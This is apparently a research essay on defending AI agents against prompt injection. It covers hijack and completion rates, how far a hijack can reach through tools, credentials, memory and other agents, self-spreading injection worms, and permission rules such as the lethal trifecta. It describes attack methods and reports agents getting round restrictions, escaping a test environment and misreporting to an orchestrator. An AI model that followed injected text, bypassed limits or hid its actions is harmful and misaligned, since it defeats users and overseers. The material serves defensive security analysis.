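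In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in the descriptions of tools that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The attacks succeeded nearly every time on GPT-4o and about 72% of the time on Qwen3 32B, the most resistant of eight models. The researchers blame what they call a "Paradox of Capability", in which a model that follows instructions carefully also follows the malicious ones. They suggest that Qwen3 sometimes "failed safely" because it couldn't manage the several steps that an attack required.

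That explanation doesn't fit very well, because Qwen3 completed 98% of the users' requests in the same tests. It also carried out 98% of the attacks meant to leak sensitive information, but only 15% of those meant to run system commands. Qwen3 could be incompetent at running system commands specifically, but it could equally have been more cautious about them. The exact rates also deserve little weight, because they don't fit the reported number of runs. Five of the six attack categories include a rate of 98%, which requires at least 40 runs per category, or 200 in total, but each model had only 160 runs.

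Neither study separates hijacking from completion, so even a solid trend wouldn't show which of the two competence affects. Other results go against a simple trend:

- In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, GPT-5 solved 89% of its users' tasks and followed 13% of injections. Llama 4 Maverick solved only 22% and still followed 17%, probably because following one took little more than a click.
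- *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes a set of attacks on agents doing legal work. They succeeded 66.2% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 30.9% on a weaker open model from OpenAI, which missed some injections because it couldn't keep enough text in view. But they succeeded only 9.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, which had no such handicap.
- In *SIR* (2026), attackers reached their goal in 30 of 50 cases on Claude Opus 4.6 but only 12 of 50 on the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

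The claim that damage grows with competence holds up reasonably well once an agent has been hijacked, but not for whole attacks, because developers can reduce the hijack rate at the same time. The more hijacks a model completes, the lower its hijack rate must be to keep it as safe. In WASP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed half of injections and completed 7% of hijacks, giving attackers an end-to-end success rate of 3.6%. A successor that completes 90% of hijacks would need a hijack rate below about 4% to be as safe. The best current models stay below that rate against fixed attacks, but not always against attackers who adapt.

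### The arithmetic of long tasks

A simple calculation shows how incompetence can protect a system very well and then quickly stop doing so. Suppose an attack takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ends the attack. The completion rate is then

*p*ⁿ

With ten steps, an agent that is 90% reliable per step completes 35% of attacks (0.9¹⁰). One that is 99% reliable completes 90% (0.99¹⁰).

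| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The same improvement in per-step reliability helps long attacks much more than short ones. Going from 90% to 99% raises the completion rate of a five-step attack from 59% to 95%, while a fifty-step attack goes from almost never working to working more often than not. A company that tests only short attacks could see little change after switching models and miss a large increase in what a hijacked agent can do.

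Real agents don't fit this model because they recover from errors. If an agent notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same 90% chance of success, each step works 99% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). The agent then completes 90% of ten-step attacks instead of 35%. Recovery also helps in scripted attacks, but it matters more in goal-only attacks, where the agent has to explore and will take wrong turns.

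The formula can also overestimate how often the agent completes the attack. Some mistakes can't be undone, like emailing the stolen file to the wrong address. The steps vary in difficulty, and if the agent can't do one of them, or lacks a permission it needs, the completion rate is zero however reliable the agent is on the others.

A hijacked agent can also return to its user's task, as GPT-4o did in some of the WASP runs, and greater competence may not make this less common. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right but has a 5% chance at each step of dropping the attacker's aim. It would complete about 54% of ten-step attacks, and perfect accuracy would raise that only to 60%. For a highly competent model, the completion rate depends mostly on how likely it is to keep pursuing the attacker's aim.

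### What current models complete when told to attack

The best public evidence on how far current models can carry a long attack comes from tests in which testers directly ask them to attack. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported results for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

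If all steps were equally hard, an agent would need about 96% reliability per step to finish 32 steps 30% of the time. It would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which is fairly close, so the simple formula fits passably here, although ten runs are too few to test it properly.

The institute then built harder networks. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had been through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.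 The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true completion rate as low as about 78%. But GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every trial, and the arithmetic predicts this kind of jump for long tasks.

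*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found a smaller jump between the same two models. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on a set of full attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a separate set of tests on real software and hardware.

In all of these tests, the testers gave the models an offensive task openly, rather than through an injection, and switched off the safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching the network in the institute's tests, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results show that lack of skill no longer reliably prevents models from completing long attacks, but they don't show whether a hijacked model with its safeguards on would complete one.

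Most hijacked agents would have a much easier task than breaking into a hardened network. The mail assistant can find the bid with a few searches and some reading. The company can sensibly start by assuming that an agent running on a leading model can complete nearly any short attack its permissions allow. It should lower that estimate only if its own tests show that the agent tends to abandon such attacks.

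### Scoring partial progress in one's own tests

The AI Security Institute counted the steps Claude Opus 4.6 completed in The Last Ones and found that it was getting halfway, which a plain success rate would not have shown. A company can measure its own agent's partial progress too, but a goal-only attack has no fixed list of steps, because the agent chooses its own route. It works better to score what the agent has achieved, such as finding the right figure, whichever tools it used.

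For the mail assistant and the bid, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test started | 1,000 | |
| Agent read the injection | 950 | 95% |
| Agent made its first tool call for the attacker | 40 | 4% |
| Agent found the bid documents | 34 | 85% |
| Agent opened the current draft | 30 | 88% |
| Agent tried to send the figure out | 9 | 30% |
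| Figure reached the testers' address | 8 | 89% |

The hijack rate is 40 out of 950, or 4.2%, and the completion rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The stages also show that the agent is good at finding the bid and that most hijacks end just before sending.

The estimate includes the first stage because testers can easily get it wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found that a reported attack success rate of 62.8% on a small Llama model was largely an artefact, because many injections had never reached the agent and the scoring was faulty. With both problems fixed, the model read the injection in 41 of 43 attacks and followed none of them.

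**Why a run stopped.** The table doesn't show why 21 runs ended after the agent had opened the draft. A tester should read those records and note whether the agent objected, went back to its user's task, made an error it couldn't fix, lacked a permission or ran out of time, because these reasons call for different responses. If the agent lost track of the address, the next model probably won't, whereas a block in the mail system will stop the message from any model for as long as the block stays in place.

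A hijacked agent may stop without having recognised the attack. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately score whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognised the attack, and whether it did the user's task. They found that agents with safe outcomes often hadn't recognised the attack, so a company should count those outcomes as luck.

In *SIR*, agents that achieved the attacker's goal usually finished the user's task as well (27 of 30 cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and all 12 on Claude Opus 4.8), so the user would usually have seen the task completed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* recorded one successful attack in tests of leading models, and the agent told the user only that the ordinary task had gone well.

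**Damage along the way.** Some stages do harm even if the attack fails later. Opening the draft harms nobody by itself, but copying the figure into a chat that outside contractors can read does harm. If the attacker wants to delete files and then demand a ransom, the deletion causes most of the damage. Testers should decide beforehand which stages count as harm and report how many runs reached at least one of them, alongside the completion rate.

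The main practical difficulty is collecting enough hijacks to estimate the completion rate precisely. If the agent completes 2 of 20 hijacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Getting even 20 hijacks from a model that follows 0.5% of injections would take about 4,000 attempts.

Testers can avoid this problem by skipping the hijack. On the test copy, they can type the attacker's aim as if it were the user's own request and count how often the agent achieves it. This usually gives a high estimate, because an agent is less likely to abandon a request from its user. But the test takes little effort, and it shows whether anything in the deployment would stop an agent that was fully committed to the attack.

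Testers can also save each hijack that failed because the agent made a mistake, up to the point of the mistake. Before the company switches models, they can have the new model continue from there. If the new model completes most of these attacks, the old model's mistakes were part of what protected the company, and the company should replace that protection before switching.

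## Tracing how far one hijack can reach

The completion rate covers one aim that a tester picked. An attacker who leaves the planning to the agent isn't limited to that aim, and the damage can spread well beyond the system the testers copied. A company therefore also needs to know the agent's reach, meaning everything it could affect if hijacked.

One way to trace how far a hijack can reach is to draw a map, starting with the agent and adding an arrow to everything it can read, change or send something to. Each new item then gets its own arrows, because a file may contain a password, the password may open an account, and a colleague's agent may read the documents in that account. A hijacked agent can follow only the arrows that the deployment creates, and how many it finds and follows depends mostly on the model's competence.

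### Tools the agent can call

Tracing a hijack's reach starts with the agent's list of tools, which can lead a long way from where the attack came in. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations with instructions in their titles. The researchers sent the invitations to their own accounts and asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. Gemini then opened the internet-connected windows of a flat, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights. Other invitations made a phone stream video of its user over Zoom, or send the titles of the user's meetings to an outside server.

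Google had taken precautions against such jumps between services. Gemini has an orchestrator, a model that plans the work and hands it to separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services. The calendar agent couldn't start the home agent, but its output went back to the orchestrator, which could start it. The injected text instructed the orchestrator to act later in the conversation.

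Nassi and colleagues rated 14 attacks with a method adapted from car security, which combines an attack's impact with its likelihood:

| Risk | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading email attack |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, turning on the boiler, switching the lights, locating the user |
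| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

They report that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk, although their list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The likelihood scores are the weak part because they average six judgements, such as how much expertise and equipment an attacker needs, and none measures how often Gemini followed the attacker's instructions. Thirteen of the 14 attacks were rated "very likely", so the ranking mostly reflects impact.

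Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injections, and says it tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. The researchers estimate that a set of defences they propose would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They rescored the attacks on the assumption that an attacker would then need months of work and a cluster of processors, but did not rerun them.

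The attackers wrote these steps themselves, so Gemini had almost nothing to plan. A competent planner given only a goal could read the tool list, notice that the home has connected windows, and check the calendar for a time when the user is out. It still couldn't open a window that the assistant can't control.

### Credentials and files it can find

An agent that has a shell (a command line) or can read files can reach more than its tool list shows, because it can use whatever is on the machine. A credential it finds there gives it access to systems that nobody considered when setting up the agent. Stolen credentials also keep working after the company shuts the agent down, and criminals were still using credentials from the Nx attack two days later.

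Agents sometimes find dangerous files without anyone telling them to look. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, asked a team of agents to describe one harmless file. In one run, the agents described the file, then explored the rest of the folder, found a malicious file and ran it. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, got a hijacked agent to read its own standing instructions and its user's files and send both out through a chat channel.

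This is probably where a competent planner adds the most. A script needs the credential's location in advance, or it has to copy everything for sorting later. A planner can search, recognise that a line in a settings file is a key to a cloud account, and try it. It may also find routes that the people who drew the map missed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites an incident that year in which OpenAI's agents got out of a filtered test environment and operated inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for days before anyone noticed. The agents hadn't been hijacked, but the incident is a reason to treat a missing arrow on the map as a guess that no route exists until someone has tested it.

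A credential's location, permissions and expiry date don't depend on the model, and copying every environment variable on a machine takes little skill.

### Memory and stored documents

An injection that gets into stored text can persist beyond the session in which the agent first read it. Brodt and colleagues distinguish injections in old emails or documents, which come back only when a search retrieves them, from injections in the agent's long-term memory, which come back in every session, whatever the user asks about.

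It is unclear how easily a stranger's text can get into that memory. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code and Codex with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In early trials, they found it difficult to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own memory files, though they give no rate for this. They then planted the instructions directly in the files, where they could affect both the current session and later ones, so the agents seem to trust what is in the files even though they guard them fairly well against outside changes.

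Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, found it much easier to infect an agent. They tested OpenClaw with five models from around the start of 2026. An infected agent in a shared chat tried to persuade a newcomer to add text to its own start-up instructions. Depending on the model, the newcomer did so in 64% to 96% of trials. In all 90 trials of a separate test, the text was still there after five restarts.

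The two results don't necessarily conflict. The models and software differ. The attacking agent in *AgentWorm* could also make three attempts of up to eight turns each and answer objections. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the retries raised the success rate of the whole attack from 54% to 78%.

A competent planner can pick the file that later sessions are most likely to load, and can word the text so that it survives being summarised. It still needs permission to write there. Zha and Wang varied the permissions in one agent framework (the software around the model) and recorded what the attack could still do:

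| What the agent may do | Attack survives a restart | Attack spreads to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Write files and send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Write files only | Yes | No |
| Send messages only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Zha and Wang used old models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the attack failed in these cases because a permission was missing. A better model would presumably fail too, unless it found another way to write or send.

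Such a route may be easy to overlook. When Zhang and colleagues blocked OpenClaw's shell, the injected text still got into the start-up file in 75% of trials, down from 79%, because the agent edits files with a separate tool. It still spread in 70% of trials, down from 76%. Running all the tools in a disposable container, whose changes disappear after the session, cut both rates to zero. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could read had this setting switched on.

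### Other agents that read its output

Triedman and colleagues studied teams in which an orchestrator assigns work to agents that browse the web, read files and run code. Their attack was a web page that looked like an error report. The browsing agent passed the report to the orchestrator as the result of its work. The orchestrator then tried to fix the supposed error by having another agent run the attacker's program.

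Across five set-ups, this succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average. Three injection texts from earlier research succeeded in 0% or 1% of runs in the four set-ups where the researchers tried them. The exact averages deserve little weight, because averaging the published rates for individual models gives higher figures in most set-ups, up to 77%. But the gap between this attack and the earlier texts is far too large for that discrepancy to matter.

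The text arrives in a web page, so this is a scripted indirect prompt injection, although Triedman and colleagues regard it as a new kind of attack. It differs from other indirect injections in that the orchestrator receives another agent's report of a problem instead of a command from an outsider. The researchers compared an attack designed for these teams with three that weren't, so the near-zero rates for those three don't show that ordinary injections couldn't be adapted.

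One agent's refusal didn't always protect the team. In one run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote one, with a comment that nobody should run it. A third agent then ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent noted in its code that the program was dangerous but told the orchestrator that all had gone well.

A more capable orchestrator seems to have helped the attacker. Stealing personal data took several steps, and it succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with the weaker GPT-4o-mini in all four comparisons (in one, 65% of runs against 42%). These rates don't distinguish how often agents were hijacked from how often hijacked agents completed the theft, and all the models date from 2024.

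### Attacks that copy themselves

An attack can spread further if each hijacked agent passes on the injected text. Morris II, from March 2024, is usually considered the first self-spreading attack of this kind, although Greshake and colleagues had shown something similar with a mock mail assistant in 2023. According to Brodt and colleagues, the Morris II text arrived in an email, stayed in the mail assistant's database and made the assistant copy it into outgoing messages, which infected the recipients' assistants.

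Lee and Tiwari measured how fast such text spreads in simulated towns, where agents running on GPT-4o met in random pairs and talked. One agent was infected at the start. In every town, all the others followed:

| Agents in the town | Turns until all were infected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 6.3 |
| 30 | about 7 |
| 40 | about 10 |
| 50 | about 11 |

The last three figures follow from published percentages. A town five times as large took only a little over twice as long to infect, because the number of infected agents can double each turn while most of the town is still uninfected.

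The spread depended on how the memory software chose what each agent recalled. Before an agent spoke, the software retrieved three memories based on how recent, relevant and important they were. A model rated importance from 1 to 10, and the infectious text included a line that got this model to give it a 10. Without that line, the average rating was 1.94, other memories crowded the text out, and the infection died out after three turns. The agents were the same in both cases, so a test that only checked whether they obeyed the text would have missed the difference.

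### Spread between agents in 2026

Whether an infection grows depends on how many agents read each infected agent's output in a given period (*k*) and on the chance that each of them becomes infected and passes the text on (*q*). The average number of new infections per infected agent is

*R* = *k* × *q*

The infection tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below.

Zhang and colleagues measured success rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5, with 63% across all 2,250 trials. If five agents read each agent's output, as they assume, *R* is 2 to 4.2. With two readers, Kimi's *R* would be 0.8. But the 40% counts only trials in which the agent also ran the attacker's command. Kimi often refused to run the command but still passed the text on, and it passed the text on in 55% of trials overall. With two readers, that rate raises *R* to 1.1, so the infection would keep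 growing among agents that show no sign of harm.

Long chains also depend on how accurately the agents copy the text. When the agents had to write it out themselves, it grew vaguer along the way and 74% of hops succeeded. When they only recommended an add-on package that contained it, 96% of hops succeeded. At those rates, about 30% of chains would survive four hops with written-out text and 85% with the package. A better model would probably copy the text more faithfully, but agents don't need that skill to recommend a package.

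OpenClaw agents talk to each other, but many office assistants don't. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests assistants that have private memories and don't communicate with each other, but whose users exchange documents. Text from an infected document enters one assistant's memory, the assistant copies it into the next document it writes, and a colleague's assistant reads that document. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hops.

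That is strong evidence that recent models can spread an attack, but the attackers had a lot of help. In the main tests, infected assistants sent each new document to a service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack text. An assistant that can't contact unknown addresses would have to reproduce the text itself, and the text then degrades with each hop. An AI agent had also tuned the attack to each model beforehand. Other researchers had earlier tried to spread an attack through coding agents' social posts, but it never made a second hop.

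Anyone who tests this on their own agents needs a strict definition of infection. *Mind Viruses* (2026) counts an agent as infected only if its files contain both the idea and directives likely to make it spread the idea in its next session. It also measures the chance of infection separately at each hop, because a text that infects one agent may be too garbled to infect the next.

Spread to just one more agent also matters if that agent has more permissions. In Zha and Wang's tests, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the attack to one with a shell, which carried out the attacker's instructions. What a stranger could do therefore depended on the two agents' combined permissions.

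### A map for one coding agent

Take a coding agent that handles public issue reports, which anyone can file. It holds a token that lets it change the project's repository, it has a shell on a developer's machine, and it can start jobs in the build system, which tests the code and publishes new versions. If an issue report hijacks it, the map might look like this:

| Distance | What the attack can reach | How |
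|---|---|---|
| One step | The project's code and instruction files | The repository token |
| | Files and credentials on the developer's machine | The shell |
| | Build jobs and their settings | Access to the build system |
| | Outside servers | The shell's internet connection |
| Two steps | Cloud accounts and other repositories | Credentials found on the machine |
| | Keys for signing and publishing releases | Build jobs that can read them |
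| | Later sessions, and colleagues' agents | Changed instruction files that they load |
| Three steps | Customer data | The cloud accounts |
| | Customers' machines | A malicious release |
| | Colleagues' other projects | Their agents, which carry the text along |

Researchers have demonstrated several of these arrows separately. The incidents that Brodt and colleagues collected include an issue report that got GitHub Copilot to insert a backdoor into a project, a support ticket used to steal credentials through the coding tool Cursor, and an attack that spread between coding assistants through shared repositories. The Nx attack went all the way to other developers' machines, but it didn't hijack an agent.

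The steps close to the agent take little skill, since one command can read a file or change a line of code. To reach further, the agent may have to recognise the right key, produce a release that still works and get it past a reviewer. An attack is therefore likely to spread further when the agent runs on a better model.

The systems furthest from the hijacked agent can account for most of the expected damage, even though an attack seldom reaches them. Suppose that 1% of hostile issue reports hijack the agent, half of those hijacks obtain the publishing key, and half of those lead to a malicious release that 10,000 customers install. Each hostile report then has a 0.25% chance of reaching customers, and the expected damage is 25 customer machines, compared with 0.01 of a developer's machine. These numbers are invented, but in this example a company that mapped only the first step would miss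 nearly all of the expected damage.

A hijack can also spread outside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that publish a tool in a public registry, where other organisations' agents find and use it, and agents that trust requests from another organisation's agent by default. The company can't map how a hijack spreads once it is outside, but it can list which of its agents publish anything that other organisations' agents read. It should also list which of its agents read material that outside agents publish, because a hijack that starts elsewhere can reach the company the same way.

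Each arrow on the map needs to be checked against the system's settings. If the build jobs that the agent starts can't read the publishing key, and the developer's machine has no copy of it, then no model has a direct route to customers' machines. A malicious change could still reach those machines in the next ordinary release, so the map also needs an arrow from the code to that release, labelled with the reviewer's name.

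## Deciding which capabilities an exposed agent should have

A company that has estimated its agent's hijack rate, completion rate and reach can combine them into one figure:

expected loss per encounter = hijack rate × completion rate × loss if completed

An encounter is one occasion when the agent reads an injection. The loss is the average cost of a completed attack, wherever on the map the damage falls. The company can multiply the result by the number of encounters it expects in a year to get a yearly cost, and compare that with what the agent is worth to it.

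### When a more resistant model is no safer

Take a company that is about to replace the model behind its agent. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack rate | 20% | 2% |
| Completion rate | 7% | 80% |
| End-to-end success rate | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Expected loss per encounter, if a completed attack costs $10,000 with either model | $140 | $160 |
| The same, if a completed attack costs $30,000 with the new model | $140 | $480 |

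The new model follows a tenth as many injections but completes about eleven times the share of those it follows, so attacks succeed slightly more often. The last row includes severity. A model that plans better may find the final bid where the old one found an early draft. If that triples the loss from a successful attack, the expected loss per encounter more than triples.

Let *h*, *c* and *L* stand for the hijack rate, the completion rate and the loss, with 0 marking the old model and 1 the new one. The upgrade lowers the expected loss if

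*h*₁ × *c*₁ × *L*₁ < *h*₀ × *c*₀ × *L*₀

Rearranging this gives the break-even condition:

*h*₁ / *h*₀ < (*c*₀ / *c*₁) × (*L*₀ / *L*₁)

If the losses are equal, the right-hand side is 7/80, or 0.0875, so the new model would need a hijack rate below 1.75%. If the loss triples, the limit is about 0.58%. A company that can't measure the new model's completion rate can assume the worst, 100%, which gives a limit of 1.4% for equal losses.

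The condition also helps identify risky upgrades. If a model already completes the attack in 80% of hijacks, its successor can raise that share by a factor of at most 1.25, so cutting the hijack rate by more than a fifth lowers the overall risk unless the loss per completed attack grows. The risky upgrade is from a model that fails at most attacks to one that completes most of them. For short attacks, most companies using a leading model have probably already made that upgrade.

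The two models are nearly tied in this example, and the formula leaves out the cost of failed attacks, which could reverse the result. The old model starts an attack but fails to complete it in 18.6% of encounters, compared with 0.4% for the new one. If a failed attack costs more than about $110, or 1.1% of the $10,000 cost of a completed attack, the new model is the better choice. An attack that deletes files before it fails could easily cost that much.

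A company may also reasonably accept a higher expected loss in exchange for a better model. At $480 per encounter instead of $140, a hundred encounters a year would cost an extra $34,000, but the better model's extra work might be worth more than that.

### Where the formula misleads

Multiplying the two rates is exact only when both come from the same encounters. Suppose half of all injections arrive by email, where the agent follows 1% and completes 10% of those, and half arrive in group chats, where it follows 39% and completes 90% of those. The averages are 20% and 50%, which suggests that 10% of attacks succeed. The true figure is 17.6%, because both rates are higher in group chats. A company should therefore calculate each channel's contribution separately and add them up. A defence can also mostly stop hijacks that would have failed anyway. In WASP, the change that cut o1's hijacks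 by about a third left its completed attacks almost unchanged.

The average loss is harder to estimate, because a few rare cases can make up most of it. If 999 completed attacks in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $50 million, the average is about $51,000. A company that had suffered a hundred such attacks would have a 90% chance of having seen only $1,000 losses.

Losses can also happen all at once. Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. A thousand employees' agents could be hijacked by a thousand separate texts over ten years, or by one web page in an afternoon. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the company may not survive taking all of it in one afternoon.

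Attackers also choose their targets, so giving the agent access to something valuable raises both the number of attacks it encounters and the potential loss. A serious attacker will look for the weakest channel, so an average across channels is accurate only for someone who picks one at random. Willison has argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an adversary will find the remaining 1%. He is right about attackers who can keep trying with little effort, but a hundredfold reduction is still worth having against mass-produced attacks.

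So the formula is better for comparing two versions of a deployment than for forecasting a year's losses. It is especially useful for deciding which capabilities an agent should have. If an attack requires a certain permission, removing that permission cuts the attack's completion rate to zero, whatever the hijack rate is. The hijack rate is the number a company knows least well, because it depends so heavily on the attacker.

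### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules start from this point and assume that a hijack will succeed sooner or later. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining these in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An attacker can steal data by injection only if the agent can read the attacker's text, access data worth stealing, and send that data out. If the agent lacks any one of these capabilities, the theft fails even if the model fully follows the injected instructions.

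Outside communication is usually the easiest capability to give up. According to Willison, when researchers reported such thefts in commercial products, the vendors mostly responded by blocking the channel used to send the data out. But he calls the ways to send data out "almost limitless", since a request to a web service, an image loaded from another site or a link the user clicks can each carry it. A single tool can combine all three capabilities. GitHub's official connector for agents could read private code and public issue reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes that revealed the private code.

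Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally

If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't work on its own, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Property C is broader than Willison's third item because it includes any change the agent makes, so the rule covers deleted files and unwanted purchases as well as theft.

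Meta applies this to an assistant much like the mail assistant that might leak a bid. The company could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by keeping sensitive data away from it. Or it could restrict C by letting the assistant send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Limiting the assistant to trusted senders protects less than it seems to, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message.

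An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it gains that access. The loss has to be permanent because text written by strangers is still in the agent's prompt.

Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. An agent that can read a lunch rota and one that can read the payroll both count as having private data. To tell them apart, a company needs to estimate how much it could lose if each were hijacked. Meta itself describes its rule as a supplement to giving each program the fewest permissions it needs.

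### When a competent agent supplies the missing property

Both rules work however competent the model is, as long as the agent really lacks the property it is supposed to lack. But people tend to classify tools by their intended purpose, and a competent agent can find other uses for them. The shell is the worst case because it can read files, change them and, on most machines, open network connections. An agent that reads strangers' text and has a shell may therefore have all three properties, even if none of its tools is listed as handling private data or sending messages.

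A hijacked agent can work around a missing permission. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a November 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding environment, in which a poisoned web page contained instructions to steal the user's cloud credentials. By default, Antigravity's file tools refuse to open files that a project keeps out of its shared code, and these files often contain passwords. After two of the tools failed, Gemini, the agent's model, reasoned that the shell might not have the same restriction and used it to read the blocked file. The attack was mostly scripted, since the injected text specified what to steal and where to send it, but Gemini worked out how to get around the restriction itself.

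Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get past limits in its fetch tool. A company therefore has to enforce limits outside the model, in systems that stay effective whatever the model tries.

Outside communication is just as easy to misjudge. Many products allow connections only to an approved list of sites, and Willison has collected cases where the list itself was the way out:

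- Antigravity's list included a site where anyone can set up a page to record incoming requests.
- The list for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, included Anthropic's own service for developers, through which researchers extracted files in January 2026.
- Salesforce's list still contained a domain that had expired, so researchers simply registered it.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had no such obvious way to send data out, but it could email its user's own inbox without approval. Opening one of those messages could pass data to an outside site, even though sending them looks like an internal action. People found all these routes in advance and wrote them into the attack. Still, each product might have passed a quick count of its properties, and an agent that plans better needs less help to find such a route.

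Counting each agent's properties separately can also miss one, because a hijack can spread to an agent with different permissions. A mail agent that can't send anything and an internal agent that reads only trusted documents may each have two properties. But if the mail agent can save a note in a folder that the internal agent reads, a stranger's text can reach the internal agent, which has the other two properties.

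A company can check its count by giving a skilled colleague exactly the agent's permissions and asking them to spend an afternoon trying to leak a dummy file. If the colleague succeeds, a competent model probably could too.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Removing a permission is the most dependable option, since its effect doesn't rest on the model's judgement. The cost is whatever useful work the permission made possible. A capability is worth keeping if

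value per year > encounters per year × expected loss it adds per encounter

Suppose that the mail assistant writes to new outside addresses 200 times a year without asking, which saves its user a minute each time. Suppose also that it encounters 50 injections a year, that 0.2% of them would leak a bid through this permission, and that a leaked bid costs $1 million. Each year, the permission then saves a little over three hours and adds an expected loss of $100,000. Even if the company has overestimated the number of injections a hundredfold, the expected loss is still $1,000 for those three hours. These numbers are invented, but a company can sometimes decide this way without knowing how common attacks are.

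OpenAI offers a version of this choice as a ChatGPT setting. Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits network requests that could carry data out. OpenAI says injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and distort its answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said users of the mode lose some functionality and that it suits people at elevated risk. Willison approves of it because it enforces fixed rules without relying on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

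When a company can't remove a permission, it can often make the permission less valuable to an attacker. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. This caps the loss if the credentials are stolen, though it doesn't make theft less likely.

**Granting a permission for one task.** Many agents need a risky permission only occasionally. If the mail assistant sends outside mail in 5% of its sessions, turning the permission off in the rest could cut the risk up to twentyfold, but only if hostile messages arrive at random. An attacker can write a message that calls for a reply, so that the assistant reads it in a session where sending is allowed. Hostile text stored in the assistant's memory can also take effect in a later session of that kind. Somebody also has to decide when a task needs the permission, because if the agent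 can get it just by asking, a hijacked agent will do so.

**Human approval.** The best recent evidence on asking people to confirm risky actions is discouraging. Willison reports on a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking and blocks actions it judges harmful, would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

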